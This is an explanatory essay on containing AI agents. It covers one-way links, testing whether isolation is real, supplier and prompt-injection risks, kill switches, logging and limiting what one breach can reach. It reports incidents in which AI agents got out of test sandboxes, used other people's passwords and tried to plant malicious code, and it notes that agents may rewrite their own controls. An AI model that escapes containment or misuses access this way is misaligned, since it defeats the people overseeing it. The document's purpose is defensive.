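The right direction for a one-way link depends on what the operator wants to protect. A power plant has to block outside commands, so its link should only send data out. CISA recommends that plants push data out to an AI system instead of giving the system lasting access to the plant's network. For a classified network, the link should only let data in, so that secrets can't leak through it. Malicious code can still enter with documents and updates, but it can't use the link to send anything out. A hospital must keep its records private and also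 protect its equipment from outsiders' commands, while software that drafts notes has to receive speech and return text. One-way links can therefore protect only some of a hospital's systems.

### Checking that isolation is real

The Natanz plant had no outside connection, but Stuxnet still got in on drives or computers that people carried inside. In tests that the company Irregular ran for Anthropic, the agents' instructions described the machines as offline when they were online. Operators therefore have to test whether a system is isolated rather than rely on a description of it.

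The simplest test of the boundary is to try to reach the outside from the agent's own machine, using every kind of connection the machine supports, while someone on the other side watches for traffic. The attempts should include ordinary address lookups, which SUNBURST used to send out information. A network test cannot detect a USB stick or a technician's laptop, so the operator also needs a list of everything people carry in.

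Operators need to repeat the measurement because a later change can open a path. If the change happens at a random moment and the operator checks every T days, the path stays open for an average of T/2 days before the next check. That is about six months with a yearly audit and twelve hours with a daily automatic test. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar problem with permissions. If a system checks an agent's permissions only at startup, an attacker can later exploit an approval that should no longer apply.

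In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's technology chief for architecture, wants more research on how to prove conclusively, for example, that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect, or that an examination of a program has found every network call it could ever make. Such an examination would work better for ordinary software than for an agent, which can write a new program afterwards. For an agent, measuring the boundary is more useful than listing everything the agent might attempt.

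Measurement would not have helped UK AISI, which opened its connection on purpose and describes this as common practice in tests of advanced models.

### Suppliers, updates and text as ways in

NotPetya reached its victims through a trusted program, and a WannaCry variant reached TSMC's factories on a new production machine. Companies and production machines now have more outside connections than they used to. Vardhan and colleagues attribute industrial networks' loss of isolation to remote access, cloud analysis and cheap networked sensors. AI adds to these connections, because some industrial devices now have it built in and may need the internet to work. A plant that has kept its network closed for years could open it by replacing a controller with one of these devices.

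CISA advises owners to ask suppliers whether a product can work without constant access to the supplier's cloud, whether the owner can switch the AI features off, and where any model runs. It recommends putting details of the AI features into the contract. An owner has more influence over a supplier before buying the equipment than after installing it.

Agents can also choose their own software suppliers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers publish malicious tools with names similar to legitimate ones, and that an agent may load new packages while it works. A Ukrainian company chose M.E.Doc once and kept it, while an agent might install several packages in an hour. The agencies recommend that operators keep a fixed list of approved tools and versions and check it regularly.

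An attacker can even get in through ordinary text. In *prompt injection*, somebody hides instructions in a document or message, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. In the agencies' example, a phishing email persuades an agent that monitors email to download malware. A scanner can look for known malicious code, but a malicious instruction can be worded in countless ways. The controlled path for updates and files therefore has to cover everything an agent reads, which is much harder than checking software.

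A legitimate update to the model can also weaken a boundary. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that earlier OpenAI models had encountered the same sandbox weakness that newer models exploited, but had given up. OpenAI could have concluded from the earlier runs that the sandbox was sound, when those models had not been capable or persistent enough to get out. Operators should retest a boundary with each new model and keep the old version so they can revert to it.

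### Limits and stop controls outside the program

Limits on an AI agent should be placed outside the agent's own program, because the agent may rewrite that program, as the Toronto worm did. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC advises organisations not to rely only on the safeguards in a model or in the software around it.

The security testers at the chip company NVIDIA recommend controls in the operating system, beneath the agent's own software, because these also cover any other program the agent starts. An agent would find it harder to alter a firewall on a separate machine, and harder still to connect a machine that has no network cable. The NCSC also recommends separating the agent from its supporting systems and from the machines that run the model, and warns that an agent may discover weaknesses in its controls. An outer layer should therefore keep working if the agent takes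 over an inner one.

An agent can do damage without bypassing any security controls. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine an agent that installs security fixes and can write to every file on a company's devices. A malicious employee asks it to install a fix and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this even when the request comes from outside the IT team. An instruction to behave responsibly might have prevented this, but removing the agent's permission to delete logs would have done so reliably.

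Human approval is another outside limit, but people cannot approve everything. The agents at Hugging Face took nearly three actions a minute around the clock, even when averaged over the four and a half days that IST reports. Anyone who had to approve actions at that rate would soon stop reading them. The agencies recommend saving approval for actions where mistakes are costly or hard to reverse, such as deleting important records, resetting systems or opening outgoing connections. The operator has to decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decides could exempt itself.

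#### Stopping an agent

The stop signals for WannaCry and Flame worked only on copies that could connect to an outside server. The NCSC wants operators of AI agents to be able to "pull the plug" at once, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. They can do this by cutting the agent's connections to the network and to its model. Without its model, an agent cannot plan anything new, but programs it has already started may keep running, so the operator needs to stop those too.

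Short-lived credentials provide a second way to stop an agent. If its credentials expire after 15 minutes, responders can end the access they provide within that time by stopping renewals, even for a copy of the agent that nobody has found. But this does not cancel other people's passwords that the agent has picked up, and OpenAI's agents used such passwords.

Speed also matters. After the 2026 incidents, the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said that detection after the fact would not be enough and called for real-time oversight. If the response to an alarm has to wait an hour for a meeting, an agent as fast as those at Hugging Face could take more than 150 further actions in that time.

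Stopping an AI that runs a physical industrial process can itself be dangerous. CISA recommends a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual control. When the Viasat attack cut communications with Enercon wind turbines, the turbines kept generating automatically, which is how a failsafe should work. Manual control is a weaker fallback because, as CISA also warns, staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to operate equipment without it, so they would have to practise with the AI switched off.

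### Records that show how far a problem spread

Stuxnet's infection records survived only in recovered copies of the worm. An AI operator can avoid such gaps by logging events to a separate computer as they happen. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that AI agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete logs.

A protected log may still be misleading. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. In the log, these changes and approvals look like the authorised agent's normal work. CISA recommends recording an AI system under its own identity, distinct from any person or ordinary machine. To explain the payments, investigators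 would also need a record of the request or document that led to each action.

Harm caused by an authorised AI agent may not count as a security incident. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the Technology Policy Institute's summary of replies to a NIST request for information, says Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that existing American definitions do not fit such cases. If a company's procedures start only when somebody gains unauthorised access, even good logs might go unread.

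Bystanders need records as well. The NCSC advises operators to make it easy for other organisations to see where an agent's traffic comes from. If the agent's traffic had been labelled this way, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI straight away. Unlike a worm's makers, most AI operators have no reason to hide the source of their traffic.

### Limiting what one breach can reach

A single administrator's password let NotPetya spread through Maersk, so the number of systems each account can open matters as much as the chance that somebody steals it. The total size of an outbreak is roughly 1/(1 − R), where R is the average number of further systems for which an intruder finds working credentials on each system entered. If R is 0.9, one breach reaches ten systems on average. If narrower accounts halve R to 0.45, one breach reaches fewer than two, whereas halving the chance of the first breach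 would only halve the expected damage.

The same applies to data. In August 2026 Beacon CRM told the more than 1,000 charities and other organisations that use its customer database software about a breach. Somebody had used compromised credentials and probably downloaded a backup containing every customer's data, according to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*. With that backup, the intruder did not have to break into each organisation's records separately.

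AI agents can create similar collections. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that an agent often has its users' prompts, internal documents and keys to other services in one place. Using separate agents for separate jobs reduces what each one holds, but adds accounts and connections to manage.

### Five paths and a shared contractor

Even a good boundary has several paths through it. A plant might have a supplier's remote connection, an update server, a station for checking USB sticks, a link to the business network and a list of permitted addresses. Suppose that each has a 1% chance per year of failing open, meaning that it lets through something it should block. If the paths fail independently, the chance that at least one of n paths fails, each with probability p, is

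P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of five independent paths has a 1% chance of opening in a given year, the chance that at least one opens is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Over ten years it rises to about 39%. Making one of the five perfect would lower the yearly figure to 3.9%, and removing two would lower it to 3.0%. The 1% is illustrative, and real rates will differ between paths. An opening leads to an intrusion only if someone or something tries it, but an attacker or a persistent agent may try all five paths.

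Suppose there are 20 such plants, and consider only the supplier's remote connection. Each plant could use a different contractor to manage it, or they could all use the same one, in which case any mistake the contractor makes would occur at all 20 plants at once.

| In one year | 20 separate contractors | One shared contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of plants with this path open | 0.2 | 0.2 |
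| Chance that at least one plant is affected | 18% | 1% |
| Chance that five or more are affected | About 1 in 730,000 | 1% |
| Chance that all 20 are affected | Practically zero | 1% |

The shared contractor does not raise the average number of failures, and it makes a year with none more likely, but any failure hits every plant at once. No plant could discover this from its own records, because its own risk is still 4.9%. Only someone who can compare several plants, such as the contractor or a regulator, would notice. This matters because plants and hospitals often rely on one another in an emergency. During WannaCry, uninfected English hospitals took in other hospitals' patients, which they could not have done if the worm had hit them all.

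A shared contractor can also undermine separate layers at a single site. If a site has two independent barriers, one behind the other, and each has a 1% chance of failing open in a given year, both would fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If one contractor sets up both from the same mistaken instructions, both could fail together once in 100 years.

This has already happened to some extent in AI testing, when agents from four laboratories reached real systems during Irregular's tests. A shared model could have the same effect. If hundreds of hospitals use one model, they may all receive a new version that behaves unexpectedly in the same week. Hospitals could reduce this risk by staggering updates, so that problems appear at a few sites first.

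### How AI systems differ from worms

A worm's makers build it to spread, whereas most AI operators want their system to stay where it is. The more likely danger is that an agent misuses access it already has or can easily get, as happened in the 2026 incidents. For most deployments, restricting an agent's permissions and connections is therefore more useful than trying to stop it from copying itself.

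Operators also usually control the hardware, or rent it from a company that does. A hospital can switch off its own server, whereas Stuxnet's makers could not switch off an infected computer in Isfahan. The largest models need machines that few bystanders own. These advantages do not apply to a worm that runs on its victims' computers, like the one from Toronto, and they end if an agent leaves programs or instructions on somebody else's machine.

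In other ways, AI systems are harder to contain. Stuxnet could carry out its sabotage without any outside connection, but a doctor's AI assistant is of little use if it cannot see patient records. The assistant's boundary therefore needs openings, and containment can fail at any of them.

An AI agent's behaviour is also harder to predict. Analysts could work out what fast16 would alter by reading its rules, but an agent has no such list of rules. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that an agent may act differently even when two prompts look identical. A successful test is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent will behave than of how ordinary software will.

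Reliability is a problem even without an attacker. A Princeton response to NIST, summarised by the Technology Policy Institute, argues that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, and contrasts this with the reliability of today's agents. If reliability here means the share of actions an agent gets right, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would average one mistake a day at 99.9% and one every 100 days at 99.999%. CISA and its partners conclude that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial plants.

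The lessons about measurement, suppliers, outside limits and narrow access apply well to AI systems because they don't depend on whether a program copies itself. The growth equation applies much less well. It would describe the spread of AI worms and perhaps of messages between agents, but it is little help in understanding a single agent with too much access.

### What isolation costs

Isolation delays security fixes because they have to arrive through a controlled path. Industrial controllers often stay in use for 15 to 25 years, long after suppliers stop supporting them, and Vardhan and colleagues explain that owners seldom install fixes because they can't easily interrupt production. Many plants have relied on isolation instead. That is less reasonable now that AI models can find software flaws, a risk that *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's cyber security agency NCSC-NZ, warns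 about. NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years and says underinvestment has left old weaknesses open.

These warnings make it riskier to rely on isolation alone, though isolation is still just as valuable. An isolated network may accumulate hundreds of known flaws, and the first infected laptop to enter can exploit any of them. But each delivery of fixes could also bring in something malicious. If one delivery in 1,000 carried something harmful, monthly deliveries would bring a risk of about 1.2% a year. A plant can lower that risk by testing each fix on a spare machine, whereas an unfixed flaw becomes more dangerous as more people learn of it. Regular, tested deliveries therefore seem better than no deliveries.

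An isolated AI system also goes out of date through model drift, which CISA warns about. Its predictions get worse because conditions no longer resemble the training data. If the plant in the generator example starts running its generator at a different load, the system may raise false alarms or miss a real fault. Somebody has to notice the drift, retrain the model and bring the new version in.

Disconnecting AI systems from the internet makes them less useful, and security testing shows this most clearly. The technology news site DIGIT reports that, for especially risky activities, the NCSC recommends a disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded in advance. This would have met much of UK AISI's need, since it had expected its agents to use the internet mainly for tools. But the tests would have understated the agents' abilities, because part of their skill is finding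 things for themselves. That seems an acceptable loss, given that one of the agents tried to put malicious code into a public project.

Elsewhere, the drawbacks of isolation depend on what the system has to do. The generator system loses very little, because readings can leave by a one-way link and a person can act on the warnings. An agent on a classified network loses live web searches but can work with documents that staff bring in. Software that drafts medical notes needs more connections, so its operators have to limit each one, for example by giving the software access only to the current patient's record and having the doctor approve each note before it is saved.

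The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend putting containment and the ability to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency until standards mature. CISA advises owners to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. For some generators, a vibration sensor with a simple alarm might be enough. It is best to ask this before installation, because once an AI system is running, staff may lose their manual skills and other systems may come to depend on it.
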